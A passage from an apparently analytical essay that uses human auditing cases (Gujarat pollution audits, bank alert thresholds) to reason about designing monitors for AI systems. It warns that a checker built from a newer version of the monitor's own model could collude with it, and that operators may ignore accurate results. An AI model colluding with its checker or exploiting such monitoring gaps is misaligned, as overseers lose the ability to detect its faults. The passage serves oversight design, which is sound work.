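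A checker can also lose its independence over time. Duflo and colleagues warn that their engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. An AI company could unintentionally create a similar problem by replacing the checker with a newer version of the monitor's own model.

### Operators that ignore accurate results

Accurate reports change little if nobody acts on them. In Gujarat, the regulator had reviewed audit reports mainly as a formality, because it considered them unreliable. More accurate reports later reduced pollution only at factories that had reason to fear a severe penalty. Merrill Lynch had useful results from below its alert threshold for years but did not change the threshold.

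The operator can reduce this risk by deciding on its response before it sees the results. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) find that when owners cannot commit to auditing in advance, an easily corrupted auditor can be useless even if the sanctions for fraud are severe. An AI company or a bank could adopt a written rule that automatically lowers the threshold whenever the share of bad cases just below it exceeds the break-even probability. Anyone who wanted to keep the old threshold or stop the tests would have to give reasons to someone outside the department that pays for reviews. Under such a rule, U.S. Bank's own test results would have loosened its alert caps by default.
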